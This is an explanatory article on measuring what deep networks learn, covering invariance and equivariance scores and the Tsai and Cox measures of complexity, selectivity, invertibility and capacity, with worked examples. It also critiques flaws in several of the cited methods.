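# Measures of feature complexity, selectivity, invertibility, capacity and attention in deep networks, compared with measures of invariance

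## Units, features and transformations of the input

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of simple calculations called layers. Training sets the weights in those calculations, and nobody decides in advance what each number produced by a layer should mean. Researchers therefore measure these numbers to try to describe what a network has learned. The best-known measure is invariance, which measures how little a number changes when someone transforms the input, for example by rotating the photograph. Researchers have also proposed measures of feature complexity, selectivity, invertibility, capacity and attention, which describe other properties of the same numbers.

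### An image in a convolutional network

LeNet-5, a 1998 network for reading handwritten digits, is a convolutional network, meaning that its early layers apply the same few weights at every position in the image. As *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) describes, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. LeNet-5 takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a 5 by 5 kernel fits into it at 28 by 28 positions. Each kernel therefore yields one number per position, and the resulting grid is called a feature map. The first layer has six kernels, so it yields six maps, or 4,704 numbers. A nonlinear function then acts on each number separately. The usual choice today is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

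The sizes below come from Imperial College London lecture notes. Pooling, which here means averaging neighbouring values, shrinks each map to 14 by 14. A second convolution produces sixteen maps of 10 by 10, and pooling shrinks those to 5 by 5. The network arranges the resulting 400 numbers into one vector and passes them through layers of 120 and 84 numbers. Each number in these layers is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, passed through another nonlinear function. In the version taught in Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, a last layer of the same kind gives ten scores, one for each digit.

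A unit is a scalar that the network computes. Its value on a particular input is its activation, and the vector of a layer's activations on an input is the layer's representation of that input. For example, the last hidden layer of LeNet-5 represents an image of a handwritten 7 as a vector of 84 activations.

The proportion of units found to be invariant can depend on what counts as a unit. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) counts every position in every feature map, once before the nonlinear function and again after it, which would give 9,408 units for LeNet-5's first convolution alone. Other researchers treat a whole feature map, also called a channel, as one unit and use its average or maximum as the activation.

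### A sentence in a transformer

Most language models use a different design, the transformer. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) follows the phrase "Data visualization empowers" through GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model first splits the text into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". It looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Small GPT-2 has twelve, according to *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025).

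Each block has two parts. The attention part lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, as a weighted average. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small fully connected network that processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the step as

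h_new = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)),

leaving out a rescaling step. The running total h is the residual stream. After the last block the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The same vocabulary applies to transformers, but a transformer layer produces a vector for each token, so a measurement must specify the token as well as the layer. A unit may be one of the hidden values inside the MLP or one of the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The hidden values are more natural to measure, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes each a distinct part of the computation. Nothing comparable singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would change the coordinates but leave the model's outputs the same. For this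 reason, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for units like the MLP's hidden values.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. Wang and colleagues give edges as typical of early convolutional layers and car headlights as typical of later ones. Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron". Barez and colleagues also require a feature to affect the network's behaviour.

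The simplest way for a network to encode a feature is with a single unit. A unit that responds to one coherent feature is monosemantic, but many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. A feature may instead correspond to a direction in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction is a list of weights, one per unit, and the strength of the feature on an input is the weighted sum of the activations. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

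One reason to expect directions is the arbitrariness of coordinates in places like the residual stream. The other is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours and two units. Picture a flat sheet with the first unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the second unit's on the vertical axis. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart:

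- red points right, to (1, 0)
- green points up and to the left, to (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue points down and to the left, to (−1/2, −√3/2)

Neither unit corresponds to a single colour. The first, for example, is positive for red and negative for both green and blue. The colours can still be read back by taking the weighted sum along each colour's arrow and using ReLU to set negative values to zero. If an image contains only red, in amount 1, the sum is 1 for red and −1/2 for green and blue, so ReLU leaves exactly the original red. If red and green are both present in amount 1, the sums are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the procedure gives the right colours at half their strength. If all three are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel, and white is represented by the same point as black.

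The scheme works as long as few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues observed the same dependence when they trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

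Superposition is less certain in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there, because polysemantic units can have other causes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple example with two features in two dimensions, where each feature's direction starts out aligned with one unit. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions.

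### Finding features and testing them

In the colour example the arrows were known. In a trained network they are not, and a sparse autoencoder is a common way to look for them. It is a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts a representation h into a longer list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from z. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, training minimises the average of

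‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt representation, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets how heavily the second term counts. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards leaving most of z at zero. The decoder holds one direction for each entry of z, and, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, these directions form the learned dictionary. For the colours, a successful sparse autoencoder would turn two activations back into three numbers, most of them zero on most images. For language models the dictionary is often four to eight times as long as the representation.

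The entries of such a dictionary are estimates and are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. They also describe an entry for "starts with S" that can fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the belief that single units are uninterpretable, which is why most researchers who trace computations through language models avoid them.

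A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict that property from a representation. High accuracy on new examples suggests that the representation carries the information, but it does not show that the network uses it, since later layers may not depend on it. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear decoder recovers. Shi and colleagues analyze two features stored in one unit, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rarely the two occur together, while a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it once both features are rare.

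Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses a unit. The researcher switches the unit off, typically by setting its activation to zero, and records what the network can no longer do. To ablate a direction w instead, the researcher subtracts (h·w / ‖w‖²) w from the representation h, which removes only the part of h that lies along w. A drop in performance means the network was relying on the removed unit or direction. The network may have been using it even without a drop, because another unit can carry the same information.

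### Transformations, invariance and equivariance

Unlike the tools described so far, invariance requires changes to the input, and it is defined only relative to a chosen set of them. A transformation set T lists these changes, such as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. The orbit of an input is the set of all versions that T can produce from it. A photograph's orbit normally contains four photographs under these rotations and 25 under these shifts. For sentences, the natural counterpart is a set of paraphrases. No formula generates these, so a person or another model has to write them and judge whether they keep the original meaning, and any measurement of invariance to paraphrase depends on those judgements.

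Let f be whatever part of the network is under study: one unit, a layer or the final output. Following Quiroga and colleagues, f is invariant to a transformation t if, for every input x,

f(t(x)) = f(x).

It is equivariant to t if there is some transformation t′ of the output such that, for every x,

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)).

Invariance is the special case in which t′ changes nothing. In the first layer of LeNet-5, for example, moving a digit two pixels to the right also moves the pattern in each feature map two places to the right, so the map is equivariant to the shift. The average over the map stays the same as long as nothing runs off the edge, so it is invariant, but it loses the digit's position. The output transformation t′ need not resemble t. Quiroga and colleagues give an example in which rotating the image slides the feature map sideways. Finding t′ in a trained network is difficult,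 which is one reason invariance is easier to measure. Trained networks seldom satisfy either equation exactly, so researchers score how far they depart from it.

### What an invariance score leaves open

Testing whether a classifier labels a cup "cup" at every angle can't distinguish a classifier that has learned what a cup is from one that labels every image "cup". The same problem arises with units inside the network. Quiroga and colleagues describe "dead activations", units whose value is the same for every image. Rotating the image doesn't change their value either, so on a plain reading of the invariance formula they are perfectly invariant. The researchers had to add a special rule to keep them from scoring as invariant.

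Removing dead units can still leave units that are invariant for trivial reasons. For example, a unit that computes the average brightness of an image is exactly invariant to quarter turns. It is not dead, because its output varies a good deal from one photograph to the next, but it has learned nothing about cups. Researchers must therefore measure something else to distinguish a unit that has learned the object from one that responds to nothing or to something trivial.

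Quiroga and colleagues list five further properties that researchers had measured, citing Tsai and Cox among others. Feature complexity is how much computation the network needs to produce a feature. Average brightness, for example, needs very little. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to some inputs than to others, for example to cups than to bowls. A selectivity score means little unless it is reported with the inputs being compared. Invertibility is how well someone can recover the input from its representation. Capacity is how much a representation can keep distinct, although Shi and colleagues found that discussions of capacity in the superposition literature alone involve seven different quantities. Attention here means which parts of the input the output depends on, not the weights a transformer uses to compute averages.

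Measures of invariance and equivariance require a set of transformations. An invariance score depends on the set chosen, so a unit that scores perfectly on quarter turns may respond completely differently when the image moves three pixels to the left. Measures of complexity, selectivity, invertibility, capacity and attention do not require such a set. Selectivity needs groups of inputs to contrast, and invertibility needs only inputs and their representations. Some methods for measuring attention do alter the input, for instance by covering part of an image, but they do so to find which changes affect the output, without expecting the response to stay the same.

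## How invariance is measured

The simplest measures of invariance use only a network's final outputs. A researcher transforms the test images, for example by rotating them by increasing angles, and records how accuracy changes. One version, the translation sensitivity map, plots accuracy against the position of the object in the image. Quiroga and colleagues call these measures accuracy-based. They can show whether a classifier handles tilted photographs, but not which layers or units produce the invariance.

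Accuracy can stay fixed while the invariance of a representation changes. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with representations made of two parts, only one of which affects the classifier's output. Changing the other part left every prediction the same but altered how far the representation moved when the researchers transformed an image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the effect ranged from 0.51 standard deviations for horizontal flips to 1.18 for cropping and resizing.

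Detecting such changes requires a measure based on activations. Such a measure can again make dead units look perfectly invariant, because their activations never change. Scores for single units usually correct for this by comparing a unit's response to transformations with its response to ordinary changes of input.

### Firing rates

In 2009 Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, proposed the first invariance score based on activations. It has four steps:

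1. Choose a threshold for the unit so that its activation exceeds the threshold on 1% of random inputs. The unit "fires" when it exceeds the threshold, and this overall proportion is the global firing rate, G.
2. Find inputs that activate the unit almost as strongly as possible.
3. Transform each of those inputs by a range of amounts, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees, and compute the proportion of the resulting versions on which the unit fires. This is the local firing rate, L.
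4. Divide, to get the score S = L/G.

When G is 0.01, a unit that fires on every transformed version scores 100. A unit that fires no more often on transformed versions than on random inputs scores 1. A unit that fires on everything also scores 1, because both of its rates are 1.

To score a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the scores of only the most invariant units in its deepest layer, for example the top 20%. They reasoned that a good network might use some units for an object's identity and others for its position, and that including the position units in the average would unfairly lower its score. Quiroga and colleagues object that the method gives no basis for choosing the percentage or for setting the firing rate at 1%.

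Transformed versions of an image can come from video instead of a formula. Goodfellow and colleagues filmed natural scenes at 60 frames per second and used the five frames before and after each image as its transformed versions. This let them test rotation in depth, where the camera shows an object from a new side. Scores rose only modestly in the deeper layers of stacked autoencoders, which are trained one layer at a time to reproduce their input. They rose more in a convolutional deep belief network, an early design with some built-in tolerance to small shifts. Its score for rotation in depth went from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second, so the second-layer units fired on roughly 19% of the neighbouring frames.

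### Normalized variance

Quiroga and colleagues do without a threshold. They take n images and m transformations, apply every transformation to every image, and write one unit's activations in a table with a row for each image and a column for each transformation. The variance along a row shows how much the unit changes when a single image is rotated or shifted. The variance down a column shows how much it differs between images that have undergone the same transformation. The score is then

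- transformation variance, TV = the mean of the row variances
- sample variance, SV = the mean of the column variances
- normalized variance, NV = TV / SV.

A score of 0 means exact invariance. Below 1, transforming an image changes the unit less than replacing it with another image does, and above 1 the reverse holds. Here are two units, each measured on two images under three rotations:

| | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Row variance |
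|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, image 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Unit A, image 2 | 6 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.04 |
| Unit B, image 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit B, image 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 |

The variance of a list is the sum of squared differences from its mean, divided by one less than the number of values. For unit A's first row, the mean is 2 and the squared differences are 0, 0.04 and 0.04, so the variance is 0.08/2 = 0.04. The two values in each of unit A's columns are 4 apart, so their variance is 8. Unit A's normalized variance is therefore 0.04/8 = 0.005. The values in each of unit B's columns are only 0.2 apart, so their variance is 0.02 and unit B's normalized variance is 4/0.02 = 200. Unit A distinguishes the images and hardly changes with rotation, while unit B does the opposite.

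For a dead unit, all six entries are the same, so both variances are zero and the ratio is undefined. Quiroga and colleagues added a rule that sets the score to 1 in this case, which is also the score of a working unit whose two variances are equal. If only the sample variance is zero, they set the score to infinity. The rule doesn't change the score of the average-brightness unit, which is still a perfect 0 on quarter turns.

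Dividing by the sample variance also removes the effect of scale. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 multiplies both variances by 100, so their ratio stays the same. This matters because the raw transformation variances differed greatly from layer to layer in the networks that Quiroga and colleagues tested. To score a whole feature map, they average each variance over all positions before dividing. Dividing at each position first would let a few positions with tiny sample variances dominate the result.

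They also tried two variants. Normalized distance replaces each variance with the average distance between pairs of values. With squared difference as the distance, this equals normalized variance, but other distances may work better when a unit's activations fall into separate clusters or when comparing entire feature maps. The other variant uses analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard test of whether the columns have different means, and gives only a yes or no. It rejected invariance for almost every unit in their test network, so it was too strict to be useful. It can also miss a change. With rows (1, 5) and (5, 1), both columns have a mean of 3, so the test finds no difference even though the transformation changes the unit's response to each image. Normalized variance gives this unit a score of 1. tmeasures' *Transformational Measures* documents a PyTorch library that computes measures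 of this family.

### What the variance scores showed

Quiroga and colleagues applied the score to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used 25 rotations, 25 changes of scale and 25 shifts, and added transformed copies of the images to the training data (data augmentation). To check the score, they trained several networks, each on a wider range of transformations than the last, and tested them all on the widest range. Normalized variance fell as the training range widened, mostly in the fully connected layers near the output.

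The firing-rate score failed the same check and often indicated less invariance in the networks trained with augmentation. This result may not apply to the original score, because Quiroga and colleagues' formula averages the local rate over all images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used only images that strongly activate the unit. With the average over all images, a unit that fires on an unrelated 1% of images after each transformation scores 1, the same as a perfectly invariant unit.

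The researchers then trained 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights. The average score of each layer was nearly the same in all 30, so the pattern across layers seems to depend little on the starting weights. The pattern changed with the dataset and the type of transformation. A network's pattern for rotation on MNIST is therefore a poor guide to its pattern for shifts, or for rotation on CIFAR10.

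The evidence for this stability is the small spread of the layer averages. Quiroga and colleagues also report a statistical test, but they appear to misinterpret it. Its null hypothesis is that the 30 networks have the same distribution of scores, so the low p-values that they take as a sign of agreement would normally be evidence against it. Both results could be true, since a layer's average can be stable across networks even if the distribution of its units' scores differs.

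The pattern formed within one or two epochs, or passes through the training data, and then stayed mostly fixed, although scores in the later layers kept falling somewhat. Untrained networks also resembled one another closely. Quiroga and colleagues are inconsistent about how the untrained pattern compares with the trained one. They call it different when discussing the first epochs, but quite similar shortly afterwards.

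The score takes fairly little computation. With 24 images and 24 transformations, it came within 10.6% of the value obtained with 2,304 of each.

### Learning what a transformation does to a layer

A high normalized variance shows that a unit changes under rotation, but the information it carried may simply have moved to another unit. To find out, a researcher has to study the layer as a whole. Lenc and Vedaldi (2018), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, did this by learning the effect of each transformation. If φ(x) is a layer's representation of an image x, and g is a transformation, they look for a single map M_g such that, for every image,

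φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x).

M_g is the output transformation t′ from the definition of equivariance, limited here to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant. If M_g is the identity, which leaves every representation unchanged, the layer is invariant to g.

An unrestricted matrix would have far too many entries to learn, so Lenc and Vedaldi let each predicted value depend only on values near the corresponding position. They fitted the map by minimizing the distance between the predicted and actual representations. In a second method, they inserted the map into the middle of a trained network, fed in transformed images, and adjusted only the map until the remaining layers classified the images correctly.

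They tested both methods on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that mislabels about 43% of ordinary photographs and 75% of photographs flipped top to bottom. Both methods recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the deeper layers, the method trained on classification recovered more, even though the other predicted the representation more closely. A small distance between two representations therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can use them in the same way.

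In a convolutional layer the map has two parts. One moves each value to its new position, and the other, a set of filters F, mixes the channels. Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to horizontal edges, lines leaning right and lines leaning left. After a left-right flip, lines that leaned right lean left. Ignoring position, F would ideally be

| | From horizontal | From right-leaning | From left-leaning |
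|---|---|---|---|
| New horizontal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New right-leaning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New left-leaning | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The horizontal-edge channel predicts itself, so Lenc and Vedaldi would count it as invariant. The other two have swapped roles, and the layer has lost no information. Lenc and Vedaldi score a channel by dividing the length of its row by its length without the diagonal entry. The ratio is 1 for the swapped channels and infinite for the unchanged one. Real channels fall in between, so the researchers replaced as many of the highest-scoring rows with rows of the identity as they could without worsening classification by more than 5%.

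By this count, the share of AlexNet's channels that were invariant to left-right flips rose from 54% in the first convolutional layer to almost 100% in the fifth. For upside-down flips it fell from 55% to 18%, and for quarter turns from 44% to 22%. The network had thus become invariant to a change that is common in photographs but not to rarer ones. "Invariant" is used more loosely here than in the earlier definition, because the channel's feature map still flips with the image. Normalized variance, which compares activations position by position, would register that flip as a change.

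Sometimes no accurate map exists. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) analyses a linear case in which the error depends on how much the transformation relies on information that the representation has discarded. For example, if a layer keeps only the left half of an image, its output is not enough to predict its response after a shift moves part of the right half into the left.

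### Whole-layer scores and the choice of distance

More recent scores for whole layers do not require learning a map by gradient descent. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, introduced one called G-empirical equivariance deviation, where G is a group of transformations such as the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. For invariance, it is

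E = the average over images x and transformations g of m(f(gx), f̂(x)),

where f̂(x) is the average of f over the orbit of x and m is a distance that the researcher chooses. Lower values mean more invariance. For internal representations, Kvinge and colleagues divide E by the average distance between the representations of different images, which does the same job as the sample variance. For the network's final class probabilities they use a standard distance between probability distributions and do not divide.

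Kvinge and colleagues found that the results depended on where in the network they measured invariance. On unfamiliar images, untrained networks had the least invariant internal representations but the most invariant outputs, even compared with networks designed to handle rotation. They suspect that an untrained network's output hardly depends on its input. If so, the output is invariant for the same reason a dead unit's is.

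The results also depended on how distance was measured. On rotated digits, networks designed for rotation were more invariant than ordinary ones by Euclidean distance but less invariant by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes how rescaling a layer's activations and adjusting the next layer to compensate changes the cosine similarities between representations without changing any predictions. Rescaling each unit separately doesn't affect normalized variance, but mixing units together would.

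Cosine similarity also makes layers hard to compare, because adding a constant to two feature maps can make them look more alike. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found that cosine-based scores in one network had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations. When they used Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean first, the figure fell to 0.11. To measure equivariance, they compared each channel's map for a transformed image with the transformed maps of all the channels for the original image, and took the best match. In a network trained on digits, the early layers scored much higher on equivariance to rotation than on invariance. This suggests that these layers contained rotated copies of the same feature in different channels, like the leaning lines above.

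Bruintjes and colleagues also compared six models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those whose early and middle layers were more equivariant to shifts tended to be more accurate, but six models are too few to establish the link firmly.

Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, separate invariance from equivariance in a single procedure. They collect a layer's activations for a batch of images and for transformed versions of the same images, and reduce each set to the directions that account for 99% of its variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds weights w_i for the original activations and v_i for the transformed ones that make the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. With ρ_i as the correlation of the i-th pair, and r pairs in all, the scores are

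S_equiv = (1/r) Σ ρ_i

S_inv = (1/r) Σ ρ_i |cos(w_i, v_i)|.

The equivariance score is high if the spatial information can still be recovered linearly from the transformed activations, and the invariance score is high only if nearly the same weights recover it. The procedure computes the coordinates for w_i and v_i separately, which is a weakness because the angle between w_i and v_i may partly reflect the choice of coordinates.

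Lin and colleagues found that in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, equivariance declined with depth from about 0.95, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within ten epochs, and Quiroga and colleagues also saw early settling with a different score. Data augmentation raised both equivariance and invariance, so a network can gain one without losing the other. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout.

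### Invariance to paraphrase

All the scores described so far start from a chosen set of transformations. Some researchers instead search for the changes that a unit tolerates, as in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025). For language, researchers usually collect paraphrases of each sentence, along with edits that change its meaning.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures invariance in models that score how well a caption fits an image. The invariance error is the average absolute change in the score when a paraphrase replaces the caption. A model that gives every caption the same score would have zero error, so the method also records how far the score drops when an edit makes the caption false by changing an object, a colour or a number.

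Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, work with a language model's internal representations, usually the vector for a sentence's last token. They record how this vector moves when they paraphrase the sentence and how it moves when they change its meaning. For a direction v in the activation space, they compute

λ(v) = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v under paraphrase).

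If edits to the meaning typically move the vector by 2 along v and paraphrases move it by 0.2, then λ is 2²/0.2² = 100. λ is roughly the reciprocal of normalized variance, so high values indicate invariance. A small constant is added to the denominator so that a direction along which the vector never moves scores zero and isn't counted as invariant.

They then search for the directions with the highest λ, which risks false positives. A representation may have thousands of dimensions, and a few paraphrases will leave most of them unchanged. Along those directions the denominator is little more than the added constant, so λ can be very large even if other paraphrases would move the vector along them. A convincing test therefore needs paraphrases that were not used in the search. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) includes such a test for a related method, which learns a single dictionary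 of directions for many sentences. Training rewards the dictionary for rebuilding changes of meaning from a few directions and penalizes any response to paraphrase. The paper reports that the learned directions also worked for styles of paraphrase held out of training.

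## Six measures from one stimulus search: the method of Tsai and Cox

Tsai and Cox (2016), in *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a search algorithm to find the changes that a unit tolerates, instead of testing a chosen set of transformations. They used the same search to measure five other properties: complexity, selectivity, invertibility, capacity and alignment with natural images. They did not measure attention. A longer version of the paper, *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015), lists it among the open questions about deep networks.

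### Searching for stimuli

Tsai and Cox treat an image as a vector x with one number per pixel. They fix the vector's length ‖x‖, which they call its energy, at E, the average for the images in the network's task. Without this limit, the search could strengthen a unit's response just by raising the contrast. The permitted images all lie on a sphere of radius E, so the angle between two images measures how different they are.

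For a single unit, the search has three steps:

1. Find the optimal stimulus x̂, the image on the sphere that makes the unit respond most.
2. Among all images at an angle of 0.1π radians (18 degrees) from x̂, find the one with the highest response, x⁺, and the one with the lowest, x⁻.
3. Repeat the second step at 0.2π, 0.3π, 0.4π and 0.5π (90 degrees), starting each search from the previous result.

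Plotting the highest responses against the angle gives the invariance curve, and plotting the lowest gives the selectivity curve. For a unit that responds to diagonal stripes anywhere in the image, the images with the highest responses would show the same stripes shifted sideways, and the images with the lowest would show them rotated. The search can find these changes without anyone specifying shifts or rotations beforehand.

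The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of images scattered around its current best guess and measures the unit's response to each. It then moves and reshapes the scatter towards the images that did best, and draws again. For a patch of 21 by 21 pixels, it may measure 44,100 responses to find x̂ and 8,820 more for each point on each curve. Tsai and Cox wanted a method that would also work on neurons in a living brain, so they used an algorithm that needs only the responses, not the network's weights.

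The algorithm may not find the best image, because a unit's response can have several peaks. Tsai and Cox ran each search twice and kept the better result. Even so, a few invariance curves rose above the response to x̂, which means the search for x̂ had missed the true optimum in those cases.

A whole layer has no single response to maximize. For layers, the researchers pick a reference image x̃, such as a photograph of a face, and search for images that maximize

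exp(−‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖),

where f(x) is the layer's representation of x. This quantity is 1 when the two representations match and approaches 0 as they move apart.

### From stimuli to scores

The complexity score depends only on the optimal stimulus:

complexity = ‖F(x̂)‖₁.

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, and the score is the sum of the waves' amplitudes. Because the energy is fixed, the sum is larger when the image contains more waves. With an energy of 1, one wave of amplitude 1 scores 1, while four waves of amplitude 1/2 score 2. The score works only with amplitudes, because power is amplitude squared, and the squares add up to the same total for every image of the same energy. Tsai and Cox, however, describe the score as a norm of the power spectrum.

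The complexity score measures how complex a picture is, which can differ from the amount of computation behind a feature. The Fourier transform of a single bright pixel has equal amplitude at every frequency, so a unit that only copied one pixel would get the highest possible score.

Invertibility is the average similarity between a reference image and n = 10 reconstructions of it:

invertibility = (1/n) Σ SSIM(x̃, x̂ᵢ).

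Each reconstruction x̂ᵢ comes from a new search, from a random starting point, for an image whose representation matches that of x̃. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. A low score may mean that the representation has lost information about the image or that the search failed.

The next two formulas use the response relative to its maximum, r(x) = f(x)/f(x̂):

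invariance = ∫ |arccos r(x⁺) − δ| dδ

selectivity = ∫ |arccos r(x⁻) − δ| dδ.

Here δ is the angle from x̂, and the integrals run from 0 to π/2. The arccosine converts a response back into an angle, so each score is the area between a measured curve and the cosine curve. Both areas are at most π²/8, about 1.23, so dividing by this number would put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

Capacity measures how varied the invariant stimuli are. The researchers search for x⁺ at 18 degrees n = 20 times, put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix, and take its nuclear norm:

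capacity = ‖[x⁺₁, …, x⁺₂₀]‖∗.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how far the columns extend in a set of perpendicular directions. If each image has an energy of 1, twenty copies of the same image give a nuclear norm of √20, or about 4.5. Twenty images that each depart from x̂ in a direction perpendicular to all the others give about 10.

A high score means that the unit gives nearly the same response to many different images, and so fails to distinguish them. The score is therefore very different from a measure of how much a representation can keep distinct.

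Alignment measures whether the changes found by the search resemble differences between real images. For a task involving faces, it is

alignment = (1/n) Σ ‖V xᵢ‖₁,

again with 20 stimuli at 18 degrees, this time starting from a photograph of a face. V rewrites each stimulus in terms of the principal components of face images, which are the patterns along which faces vary most. The sum is small when a few components are enough to describe the stimulus, so a lower score means better alignment. Tsai and Cox compute it separately for the invariant and the selective stimuli.

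### Scores for a few simple units

The cosine is the baseline because it is the response curve of the simplest possible unit, one that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x. For an image of energy E at an angle θ from w, this inner product equals ‖w‖E cos θ. It is largest when θ is 0, so the optimal stimulus points in the same direction as w and gives a response of ‖w‖E. An image at an angle δ from the optimal stimulus is also at an angle δ from w, and its relative response is

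r = ‖W‖E cos δ / ‖W‖E = cos δ, writing W for w.

This holds for every image at that angle, so the highest and lowest responses are equal and both curves coincide with the cosine. Since arccos(cos δ) − δ is 0, the unit scores zero on both invariance and selectivity.

The average-brightness unit is of this kind, with equal weights for all pixels. By normalized variance, it was perfectly invariant to quarter turns, but here its invariance is zero. Its complexity is also the lowest possible, because its optimal stimulus is a uniform image. These scores no longer make it look like a unit that has learned to recognize an object.

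Now add a threshold at half the maximum, so that the unit's response is zero unless w·x exceeds ‖w‖E/2. The relative response becomes 2 cos δ − 1 up to 60 degrees and 0 beyond that:

| Angle from optimum | Weighted sum | With threshold | Arccosine of the thresholded response | Gap from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.95 | 0.90 | 25.6° | 7.6° |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.62 | 51.8° | 15.8° |
| 54° | 0.59 | 0.18 | 79.9° | 25.9° |
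| 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 90° | 18° |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 90° | 0° |

All images at a given angle still produce the same response, so the invariance and selectivity curves are still identical. They now lie below the cosine, and the area between them and the baseline has two parts:

- from 0 to π/3, ∫ (arccos(2 cos δ − 1) − δ) dδ ≈ 0.248
- from π/3 to π/2, ∫ (π/2 − δ) dδ = π²/72 ≈ 0.137.

The total is about 0.385, or 31% of the maximum. The selectivity score is reasonable, because the threshold narrowed the unit's response. The invariance score is also 0.385, even though the unit now tolerates less change in every direction.

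This error occurs because the absolute value in the formulas treats area below the baseline the same as area above it. The reverse error is worse, because a dead unit with a positive value has r = 1 at all angles and so gets the maximum score for selectivity as well as for invariance. Both errors would be fixed by dropping the absolute values and using δ − arccos r(x⁺) for invariance and arccos r(x⁻) − δ for selectivity. The thresholded unit would then score −0.385 for invariance and 0.385 for selectivity. In Tsai and Cox's experiment, the average invariance curve stayed above the cosine, so the error probably had little effect on their averages, though it may have affected individual units.

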